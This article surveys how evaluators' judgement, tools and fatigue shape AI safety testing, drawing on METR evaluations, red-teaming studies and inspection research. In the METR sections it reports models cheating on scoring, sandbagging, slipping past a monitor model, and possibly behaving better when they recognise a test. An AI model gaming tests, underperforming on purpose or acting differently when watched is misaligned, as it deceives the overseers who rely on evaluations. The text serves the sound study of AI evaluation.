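# Human Factors in Testing AI Systems: How Evaluators' Judgement, Pressure and Tools Affect What Gets Found

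## What do people decide when they test an AI system?

An AI evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and governments, customers and researchers use the results to judge whether the model is safe enough or good enough for some purpose. Computers do much of the work, but people choose what to look for, build the test, read the output and decide what to publish. Human factors, or ergonomics, studies how people's abilities and limits interact with their tasks, tools and workplaces, and how to arrange work so that people make fewer errors. In AI evaluation, the issue is how much a result depends on the system and how much on the evaluators, the people or teams who design, run and interpret the test. They hope to find faults, meaning harmful behaviours, dangerous capabilities or defects.

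Evaluations come in a few main kinds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. In red-teaming, people try to make a system behave badly to find its faults. In human rating, people judge a system's answers directly, for instance by marking them on a scale or picking the better of two. In third-party review, an organisation outside the developer tests a model or checks the developer's own safety claims. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), for example, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and the model's developer took part in twelve of them.

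### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2025 METR spent two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but the test is a good example to follow because the published report explains most of the choices made. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for documenting evaluations, has separate headings for scoping, task construction, elicitation, metrics and the presentation of results, and METR's decisions came up in roughly that order.

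METR first had to choose which risks to test for, and picked two. One was that AI systems would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other, "rogue replication", was that a system could acquire and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of people. The evaluators left out misuse, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its makers intend). They also left out most of the risk that an AI would sabotage its own developer, which they had assessed for the previous model, GPT-5. They had found it hard to say which kinds of sabotage should count, and thought a convincing answer might need much closer cooperation with the developer.

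People often seem to leave a risk out of testing because it is hard to measure, according to people in the field. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what is most important. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave the example of a New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. Givens said that when advocates asked why the law did not cover disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

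METR next chose 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person, in most cases by timing contractors. The evaluators then fitted a curve of the model's success rate against task length to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. They call this the 50% time horizon, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was about 2 hours 42 minutes. The figure depends on who wrote the tasks and how well they wrote them. In the failed runs, the evaluators found seven tasks that were ambiguous or relied on tools the model did not have, and removing them raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. Estimates for the same models changed, mainly because of the new task list and random variation between runs.

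To set up the model, evaluators choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. They also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. METR used its own scaffold and allowed 32 million tokens (short chunks of text) per attempt, its highest limit up to then, though the gains were modest beyond 5 million. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimated horizon was below one hour. The comparison is rough because the two scaffolds did not run on exactly the same tasks, but a team that had used the developer's scaffold would probably have reported a much weaker model.

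When an AI system is tested, somebody has to decide which version of the model counts. METR, for example, received an early version of a model on 4 November and another version on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. Except where noted, the results in the report date from after METR was told about the bug.

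Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. The evaluators wanted to know whether the model had cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring. They used another model, GPT-5, as a monitor to check 385 runs, and it flagged 27 as suspicious. People read those 27 transcripts and decided that 14 showed real cheating.

METR then had to decide how to score the 14. It counted them as failures, which cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes but made little difference to the conclusion. The same decision mattered far more in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had run on that scaffold. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the cheating runs were thrown out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted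 as success. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

Scoring rules can affect a test's result even when nobody cheats. In a small trial on real software tasks, METR (2025) found that an AI agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Baek, Kim and Hur's *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) used AI models to grade the output of systems that advise doctors. Whether the grades showed meaningful differences between the systems depended mainly on the scoring protocol, particularly whether the grader had a rubric written for the individual patient. The wording of the grader's prompt and the choice of grading model mattered less.

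Evaluators also have to decide what a score implies about risk. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected the trend in time horizons six months ahead, made a pessimistic estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes, and judged that a model at that level would be unlikely to cause either of the two risks. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI, such as that training had not suppressed relevant capabilities, which it assumed were true and did not verify. Evaluators rely more on judgement as models become too capable for the tests to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. It concluded that the model was probably in line with the trend, based partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic.

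Finally, someone decides what the public gets to read. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. In METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

### How a fault reaches the report

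For a fault to reach a report, four things have to happen. The test must elicit it, meaning that the model actually shows the behaviour. An evaluator must see the part of the record where it appears. The evaluator must recognise it as a fault. And somebody must report it. Each step depends on the ones before, so the chance of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities (the bar means "given that"):

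P(fault reaches the report) = P(elicited) × P(seen | elicited) × P(recognised | seen) × P(reported | recognised)

Suppose, for illustration, that the four values are 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each is fairly high, but their product is about 0.40, so the report would mention only about four of every ten faults in the model. Perfecting one step would still leave many faults unreported. If evaluators saw everything that the test elicited, the 0.7 would become 1 and the product would rise only to about 0.58.

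Nobody has measured all four values for a real AI evaluation, but examples of how each could fall short are easy to find. A weak scaffold can keep a dangerous capability from showing up. Limited access can stop evaluators from seeing evidence that exists. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without the company's prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that it is employees who tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to talk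 to more employees and that it expects the arrangement to deepen. Recognition can also fail, as when a scorer relies on automatic tests and passes code that a careful reader would reject.

### Misses, false alarms, bias and noise

A miss is a fault that nobody reports, and a false alarm is a report of a fault that isn't there. A monitor that flags more runs will usually miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, 13 of the monitor's 27 flags for cheating were false alarms, as were all seven of its flags for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Human readers caught these before they reached the results, though this took some reading time. The number of false alarms per real fault also depends on prevalence, the share of inspected items that contain a fault.

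Misses are harder to count, because nobody reports reading the 358 runs that the monitor let through. METR had the monitor's record on older material, where it had caught 95% of known cheating by other models and 79% of sandbagging examples that researchers had made for the purpose. But the evaluation results can't show whether the monitor did as well on the new model. If the 95% rate held, 14 confirmed cases would imply about one miss. If the new model cheated in unfamiliar ways and the monitor caught only half, it would have missed another 14 cases.

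Errors in scores and ratings can be bias, which is error in one direction, or noise, which is scatter between evaluators or between one occasion and the next. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human rating, describes a bias towards long answers, which raters may prefer quite consistently even where length has nothing to do with correctness. Fatigue, vague criteria and different readings of a rating scale can all add noise.

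The distinction matters because more evaluators cure only one of the two. If their scatter is independent, the expected squared error of an average over *n* evaluators is

bias² + noise² / *n*

where noise is the standard deviation of a single evaluator's score. Take evaluators who score 5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10. One evaluator has an expected squared error of 25 + 100 = 125. Four have 25 + 25 = 50. With a hundred the figure is 26, and almost all of what remains is bias. Extra tasks work in much the same way. When METR enlarged its task set, the upper end of the uncertainty range for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. No number of extra tasks would settle whether cheating should count as success, and a wrong rule there would push every result the same way.

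Evaluators can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* distinguishes questions of taste or culture, where a spread of ratings may be the correct finding, from questions such as whether a drug combination is dangerous, where disagreement is a sign that someone is wrong.

### Inspection and auditing as comparisons

Few experiments have studied AI evaluators directly, so it makes sense to look at older kinds of work that resemble theirs. An industrial inspector checks one item after another for a defect that is usually absent, much like a person reading transcripts. An auditor, like a third-party evaluator, examines a company's claims about itself, largely from records that the company supplies. At the National Academies workshop, Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan suggested that AI evaluation could learn from existing audits, and Laura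 Weidinger of Google DeepMind pointed to safety engineering in aerospace. Neither suggestion came with a test of how well the lessons transfer.

The comparison works best for the middle of the chain, where a person must notice something in a record. An inspector of metal parts normally has a list of defects to look for, and an experimenter can plant a known number of them and count how many the inspector misses. There is no agreed list of AI faults. Researchers can plant examples, as they did with the artificial sandbagging, but the catch rate on those may be a poor guide to how well people would catch kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

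The model under test also changes, so evaluators may not be testing the version that will be released. On 9 November 2026, METR (2026) published a summary about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that consisted of observations from 23 September on an early snapshot of the model.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. METR expected this to be relatively easy for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the fault never appears in the transcript, so careful reading will not find it. Anthropic has tried to measure how often recognition matters by using tools to read a model's internal states and having a language model grade the result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, the level at which awareness of being in a test seems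 to shape a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema finds that Anthropic's confusing wording leaves the true prevalence unclear, and notes that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, so readers cannot tell whether the audits make the model look safer than it is.

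## Do different evaluators find the same faults?

Usability researchers have studied this question since the 1990s. In a usability test, people try out a product such as a website while evaluators watch for places where the design confuses them. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, gave four evaluators the same videotapes of four test sessions, and each evaluator analysed the tapes alone. Together they found 93 problems. All four found 20% of them, and 46% were found by only one evaluator. This tendency for evaluators to report different faults in the same system is now called the evaluator effect.

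The evaluators differed over serious problems as well as trivial ones. Each evaluator picked the ten most severe problems from the full set of 93, and no problem was on all four lists. Eleven were on more than one list, and at least two of the evaluators had missed four of those eleven when they watched the tapes. A company that hired only one of them could easily have missed a problem that several of the others ranked among the worst.

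Hertzum and Jacobsen later reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003). The studies covered three common methods, including watching users think aloud and cognitive walkthrough, which has a strict procedure. Average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, and no method was consistently better than the others. Both novice and experienced evaluators showed the effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute it to vague procedures, vague criteria for what counts as a problem, and vague goals, which lead evaluators to set different tasks. If almost anything can count as a problem, some of the problems that only one evaluator reports may be false alarms.

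The usual measure of agreement is the number of faults that both evaluators found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. If one evaluator finds 20 faults and another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, they have found 30 different faults and their agreement is 5/30, or about 17%. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collects 33 such figures, with a median of 27%. The lowest, 4%, came from a comparison of four teams that tested the same calendar program. They reported 162 problems, only one of which all four teams found. When evaluators had watched the same users, the median was 59%. Some of the 33 figures come from the same studies, so both medians are rough.

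This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from running different tests, though people still disagree a lot when they look at the same recordings. Two teams that each red-team a model in their own way are more like the calendar teams, while two people who read the same transcripts are more like the evaluators with the videotapes. The percentages may not apply to AI.

### When are two reports about the same fault?

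All these figures depend on which reports someone counts as the same fault. Suppose one red-teamer reports that a model gives out drug recipes when asked for a scene in a novel, and another reports that the same model drops its safety rules in role-play. These could be one fault or two. If two evaluators report ten faults each, a strict reader who finds 2 matches will put the evaluators' agreement at 2/18, or 11%, and a generous reader who finds 5 will put it at 5/15, or 33%. Only one of the studies Sauro reviewed defined when two reports counted as the same problem.

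Hornbæk and Frøkjær, of the University of Copenhagen, tested how much this matters. Fifty novice evaluators ran usability tests and then matched the resulting problems, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%. Individuals, teams and experts all produced evaluator effects of similar size, but they fundamentally disagreed about which problems were alike. Hornbæk and Frøkjær do not assume that a correct matching exists. Their objection is a good reason to distrust any exact percentage, but it weakens the general finding less, because the effect appeared whoever did the matching.

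### How many evaluators are enough?

If one evaluator misses a lot, the obvious response is to use several. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a simple model to 11 studies to predict how much each extra test user or evaluator would add:

found = N(1 − (1 − λ)^k)

Here N is the number of faults, λ is the chance that one evaluator finds any given fault, and k is the number of evaluators. If the evaluators work independently, they all miss a given fault with probability (1 − λ)^k, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − λ)^k. The average λ across several studies was 0.31, though it varied widely. At that average, one evaluator finds 31% of the faults, two find 52%, three find 67% and four find about 77%. Each new evaluator adds less than the one before, because more of the faults they find have already been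 found.

The popular rule that five test users will find 85% of a product's problems comes from the same formula. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* points out that the rule covers only problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks they were given. Finding rarer problems takes more users, and adding users won't reveal problems in parts of the product that the tasks don't cover.

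The formula also treats every fault as equally easy to find, which doesn't fit the videotape study. If each of the four evaluators had an even chance of spotting each problem, there would be 16 equally likely combinations of who found it. Excluding the one in which nobody does, four of the remaining 15 have a single finder (27%) and one has all four (7%). In the study, 46% of the problems found had a single finder and 20% were found by all four. A lower λ would give more problems with a single finder but fewer that everyone finds, and a higher one would do the reverse, so no single value fits. The most likely explanation is that some problems were obvious and others were hard to see.

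When faults differ like this, the formula overestimates how many the evaluators will find. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and each evaluator has a 60% chance of finding any given easy fault and a 2% chance of finding any given hard one. The average is still 31%, so the formula predicts that four evaluators will find 77% of the faults and ten will find 98%. But four would actually find about 53%, and ten only about 59%, because they would quickly find nearly all the easy faults and then make slow progress on the hard ones.

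Evaluators also differ in how many faults they find, so measuring only one person can give a poor estimate of what two would find together. Say one person finds 52% of faults and another finds 10%, and all the faults are equally hard. Together they would find about 57%. Someone who assumed both were as good as the stronger evaluator would predict 77%, while assuming both were as good as the weaker one would give 19%.

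Red-teamers seem to differ widely in output and skill. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on early language models from 324 US crowdworkers. About 50 of the workers produced around 80% of the attacks. Some were much better than others at getting harmful answers, and some boosted their output by repeatedly filling in one template. Evaluators also may not be independent. People with similar training or the same instructions are likely to look in the same places, so a second evaluator may find fewer new faults than the formula predicts.

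### Estimating the faults that nobody found

The overlap between two evaluators can give a rough idea of how much they both missed. The method is called capture-recapture, after a way of counting wild animals by marking some and seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. Take the pair from earlier, where A finds 20 faults, B finds 15 and 5 are on both lists. B found 5 of A's 20 faults, or a quarter. If B also found a quarter of all the faults there are, then B's 15 are a quarter of the total:

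estimated total = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

The two have found 30 different faults between them, so about 30 are still unfound.

The estimate is too low if both evaluators tend to find the same easy faults. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and each evaluator has a 70% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 7.5% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. Each would find about 20 faults, and about 10 would be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The method would then estimate a total of about 40 faults instead of 100. Some faults are nearly always easier to find than others, so it's usually safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

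The estimate can also be too high. This happens if A specialises in cybersecurity and B in medical advice, because they will share few faults even if each has found nearly everything in their own area. False alarms raise it too, because they lengthen the lists without adding many matches. The estimate is also very sensitive to the number of shared faults. For the lists of 20 and 15, counting 3 matches instead of 5 would make the estimated total 100, and counting 7 would make it 43.

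Neither calculation covers faults outside the area that the evaluators searched. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) applies this point to claims that automated red-teaming has made human evaluators unnecessary. A benchmark measures how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that the developers chose in advance, and anyone who searches only that set will miss the harms they left out. Gaikwad gives the example of a current open-weight model, where non-English prompts revealed harms that English benchmarks miss, and argues for evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers'.

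### When institutes run the same AI test

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each ran the same tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 405B model and compared their results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Their first results differed even on a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, where the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same examples.

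The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different rules for extracting the final answer from its output. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The first score wouldn't have looked obviously wrong on its own, and the comparison led the teams to check it.

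On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the UK team recorded a score of 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the US's 82.7. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions, while the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt. The teams had chosen different levels of elicitation, and none had made a mistake.

The network now has ten members and is called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes its second joint exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which tested AI agents, meaning models that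 use tools to carry out tasks. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Institutes read the records of what the agents did and marked each record as a pass or a fail.

Annotators sometimes disagreed about the same record, with one person seeing harm where another saw none. Some marked cases as impossible to judge more readily than others did. A few tasks were ambiguous. For example, it was unclear whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, or whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Seah and colleagues recommend that teams settle such questions for each task before they start marking.

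The main agreement figures in this exercise compare people with model judges, which are language models used to grade other models. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Some disagreements were clear errors. In one case, a judge identified that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. Others were closer to differences over the grading rules, as when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The human annotators failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

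For the cybersecurity tests, the teams first ran a baseline with the same settings. This makes results easier to compare, but it can lead every team to make the same mistake. One task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 out of 10 attempts to fail. Any team using that task would have underestimated the agent in the same way, so agreement between teams would not have shown that the score was right.

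### Two reviews of the same hiring audits

Local Law 144, New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, has produced a rare public case of two official bodies checking the same material. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 bias audits that companies had posted online and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential issues, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's account of the Comptroller's December 2025 report. Both counts come from reading the posted audits, not from testing the hiring tools.

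The law sets out what companies must do, so the gap of 1 to 17 is hard to attribute to different values. The Comptroller blamed poor procedure, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. However, the Comptroller was auditing the department's enforcement, so its staff had a reason to look hard for things the department had missed. The 17 were also potential issues, and some might turn out not to be real ones. The case is good evidence that a first review can be superficial, but weaker evidence about how much two equally careful reviewers would differ.

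### What counts as a successful attack?

In red-teaming, evaluators can read the same answer, notice the same sentences and still disagree about whether the attack worked. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale for how well the attacker had got the model to "say something bad". They measured agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that allows for the agreement people would reach by chance:

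kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If raters agree on 80% of cases when chance alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.5. Kappa between the three reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32. It rose only to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' ratings of their own work.

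Part of the trouble may have been a lack of knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues were not sure the crowdworkers knew enough to judge, for example, whether instructions for making a bomb were dangerous. A rater who doesn't know whether the instructions would work can only guess how harmful they are.

Many researchers now use software to decide whether an attack succeeded, but different programs can give different results. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight automated scorers from this literature to the same 1,040 answers from two older Meta models. The scorers ranged from a program that looks for phrases of refusal to language models with detailed grading instructions. All eight gave the same result for 89%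 of the answers, rejecting 918 and accepting 10, but most of these answers were plainly harmless. The 112 answers on which the scorers differed included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had marked as successful attacks.

The choice of scorer could change which model looked safer. One scorer marked 4.4% of Llama-2's answers and 1.9% of Llama-3's as successful attacks, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another marked 3.5% and 7.7%, respectively. The human labels showed little difference between the models, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The paper's first author assigned all the human labels, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

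Wan and colleagues trace the disagreements to three sources. The first is error, as when one scorer flagged answers that mentioned bombs even when the model was refusing to help. The second is the cutoff for success. On one five-point scale, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. The third is that the scorers had different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, a model wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two scorers flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody that would mislead nobody.

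More care or better software could fix the error about bombs, but it wouldn't settle what to do about the pirates. The human annotator's guideline also involved choices that someone else could reasonably make differently. For requests about weapons or hacking, an answer counted as harmful if it gave the steps, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, an answer counted only if it could plausibly do harm.

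Showing evaluators each other's evidence and reasons can help explain why they disagree. If one then admits to missing something, the disagreement came from an error, as it did with the institutes' arithmetic scores. If they agree on what the model did and what would probably follow, but still disagree about whether it is acceptable, they are applying different standards. Averaging across different standards may produce a figure that matches nobody's view, so reporting the result under each standard is more informative.

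### Who the evaluator is

Some disagreements follow from evaluators' backgrounds. For *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 225 people to attack a Google model and 286 to judge the results, and many did both. Some of the attacks tried to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race or gender. Judges from the targeted group tended to see more harm in the resulting conversations than other judges did. Only 17% of these conversations had judges from both groups, so the comparison is mostly between ratings of different conversations.

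The difference could mean that members of the group recognised insults that outsiders missed, or that they had a lower threshold for calling something harmful. Weidinger and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because they treat lived experience as a form of expertise. In their study, two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale and gave their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both sets of reasons and added another rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

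Members of a targeted group can also carry out the attacks themselves. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and the participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express that prejudice. They made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. The study can't show that participants found more than outsiders would have, because it had no comparison group and participants graded their own attempts.

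It does show what participants brought to the work. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some areas wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He had a chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then gossips about him to a friend. Participants also consistently marked answers as harmful when they treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it by their own efforts. An outsider might have passed these answers as accurate.

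Participants' distress and negative emotions rose sharply between the start and end of the task, even though Kim and colleagues had already turned away seven applicants whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggested a risk of trauma. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their own group, although their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Each participant received $38 for a session of two hours or more. Many still valued the chance to help make AI systems fairer, and 14 said they had too little time to attack the chatbots.

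## Why do attentive inspectors miss rare faults?

Evaluators look in different places, which explains many of the faults that any one of them misses. But even a careful person who looks at every item tends to miss a larger share of the faults when faults are rare. Most transcripts from an AI test are harmless, so anyone who reads them in bulk has this problem. Psychologists usually explain these misses with signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar in the 1950s. The theory treats an inspector's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones as separate from the amount of evidence the inspector requires before reporting a fault.

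### Sensitivity and the criterion

The theory assumes that each item arouses some amount of suspicion in the inspector. Faulty items arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so some sound items seem more suspicious than some faulty ones. The inspector reports every item that arouses more suspicion than a certain cutoff, called the criterion. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows one bell curve for sound items and another for faulty items, both with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

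An experimenter can calculate both quantities from the hit rate, which is the share of faulty items that the inspector reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the inspector reports:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The criterion, c, is 0 when the cutoff lies midway between the two averages. An inspector with a positive c needs stronger evidence than this midpoint to report a fault, and one with a negative c reports faults on weaker evidence.

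A transcript reader with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion reports 84% of the faulty transcripts and 16% of the sound ones. If 100 out of 10,000 transcripts contain a fault, the reader finds 84 of them, misses 16 and raises about 1,570 false alarms. Someone who passed all 10,000 without reading them would make only 100 errors.

Now suppose the reader wants to make as few errors as possible, and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Sound transcripts outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so the reader should report a transcript only if its level of suspicion is at least 99 times as likely to come from a faulty one. In this model, that likelihood ratio is e^(d′x) at a distance x above the midpoint. Setting it equal to 99 gives the best criterion:

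c = ln(99)/d′ = 4.6/2 ≈ 2.3

With this criterion, even a reader who pays full attention throughout misses about 90% of the faults, while raising only about five false alarms. The total is 95 errors, slightly fewer than from not reading at all.

In safety testing, a miss is usually far worse than a false alarm. If it is *k* times as bad, the best criterion falls to ln(99/*k*)/d′. The figures below are for the same reader and 10,000 transcripts.

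| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best criterion | Faults found, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 44 | 160 |
| 99 | 0 | 84 | 1,570 |
| 1,000 | −1.2 | 98 | 5,560 |

Telling people to be more careful about misses can move them down this table, but each step gives them many more false alarms to check. Only greater sensitivity can reduce both misses and false alarms. With a d′ of 3, and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the reader would miss 51% of the faults instead of 90% and raise about a dozen false alarms.

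### What happens when targets become rare

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people gave up sooner. At the lowest prevalence, they stopped searching in less time than it took, on average, to find a tool.

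Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips of the hand, because people who have pressed "absent" hundreds of times may press it again before they can stop themselves. When they let participants correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave the same option to people searching harder images modelled on airport baggage, but they still missed rare targets much more often than common ones. Slips therefore seem to explain the effect only in easy searches.

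Experienced professionals show this effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read just those 100 cases, half of which had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. This is probably the best evidence that the effect matters outside the laboratory, since the images were identical and the readers were experts with a strong reason to avoid misses.

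When faults are rare, inspectors seem to need more evidence before reporting one (their criterion shifts), while their ability to tell faults from non-faults (their sensitivity) stays about the same. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found this pattern in a series of search experiments, in which several attempts to improve people's criterion failed. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback did help, which is one reason to consider planting known faults in an inspector's work.

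Factory inspectors also usually miss 20% to 30% of defects, according to See's *Visual Inspection* (2012), a review for Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons. In a later study (See, 2015), 82 inspectors from the weapons programme checked 140 precision parts for eight kinds of defect. They missed 15% of the defective parts and rejected 35% of the good ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a criterion of about −0.3, so they missed those defects despite leaning towards rejecting parts. If one part in a hundred were defective, inspectors with these error rates would reject about 41 good parts for every defective one they rejected.

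### Long sessions, late nights and first impressions

Mackworth (1948) began the study of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, after concerns that wartime radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step round a clock face every second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. These double jumps happened 12 times in each half hour, or on about 0.7% of the pointer's moves. The volunteers missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

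Part of this decline is another shift in the criterion, as people come to expect no faults. Parasuraman (1979) found that sensitivity also falls when items arrive quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Someone who grades model outputs at a fixed pace against a memorised policy works under fairly similar conditions, unlike someone who reads transcripts at their own speed with the policy open beside them.

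The large study closest to AI rating is Microsoft's *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), which examined the routine work of people who rate web pages for the search engine Bing. The judges had passed a qualifying test, auditors checked their work, and they earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush. Even so, their average score on a 100-point scale varied with the time of day, from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 points above it, and was lowest between 2 and 6 in the morning. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for different judges working at different hours.

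Bing's engineers usually compare versions of the search engine that differ by at most a few points. If judges rated one version before dawn and the other at lunchtime, the time of day could determine which scored higher. A similar error nearly occurred in April 2021, when a score that normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day fell by almost 1.5. The score returned to normal after a fresh set of ratings. Thomas and colleagues suspect that a religious festival had left some judges tired or hungry, but could not confirm it.

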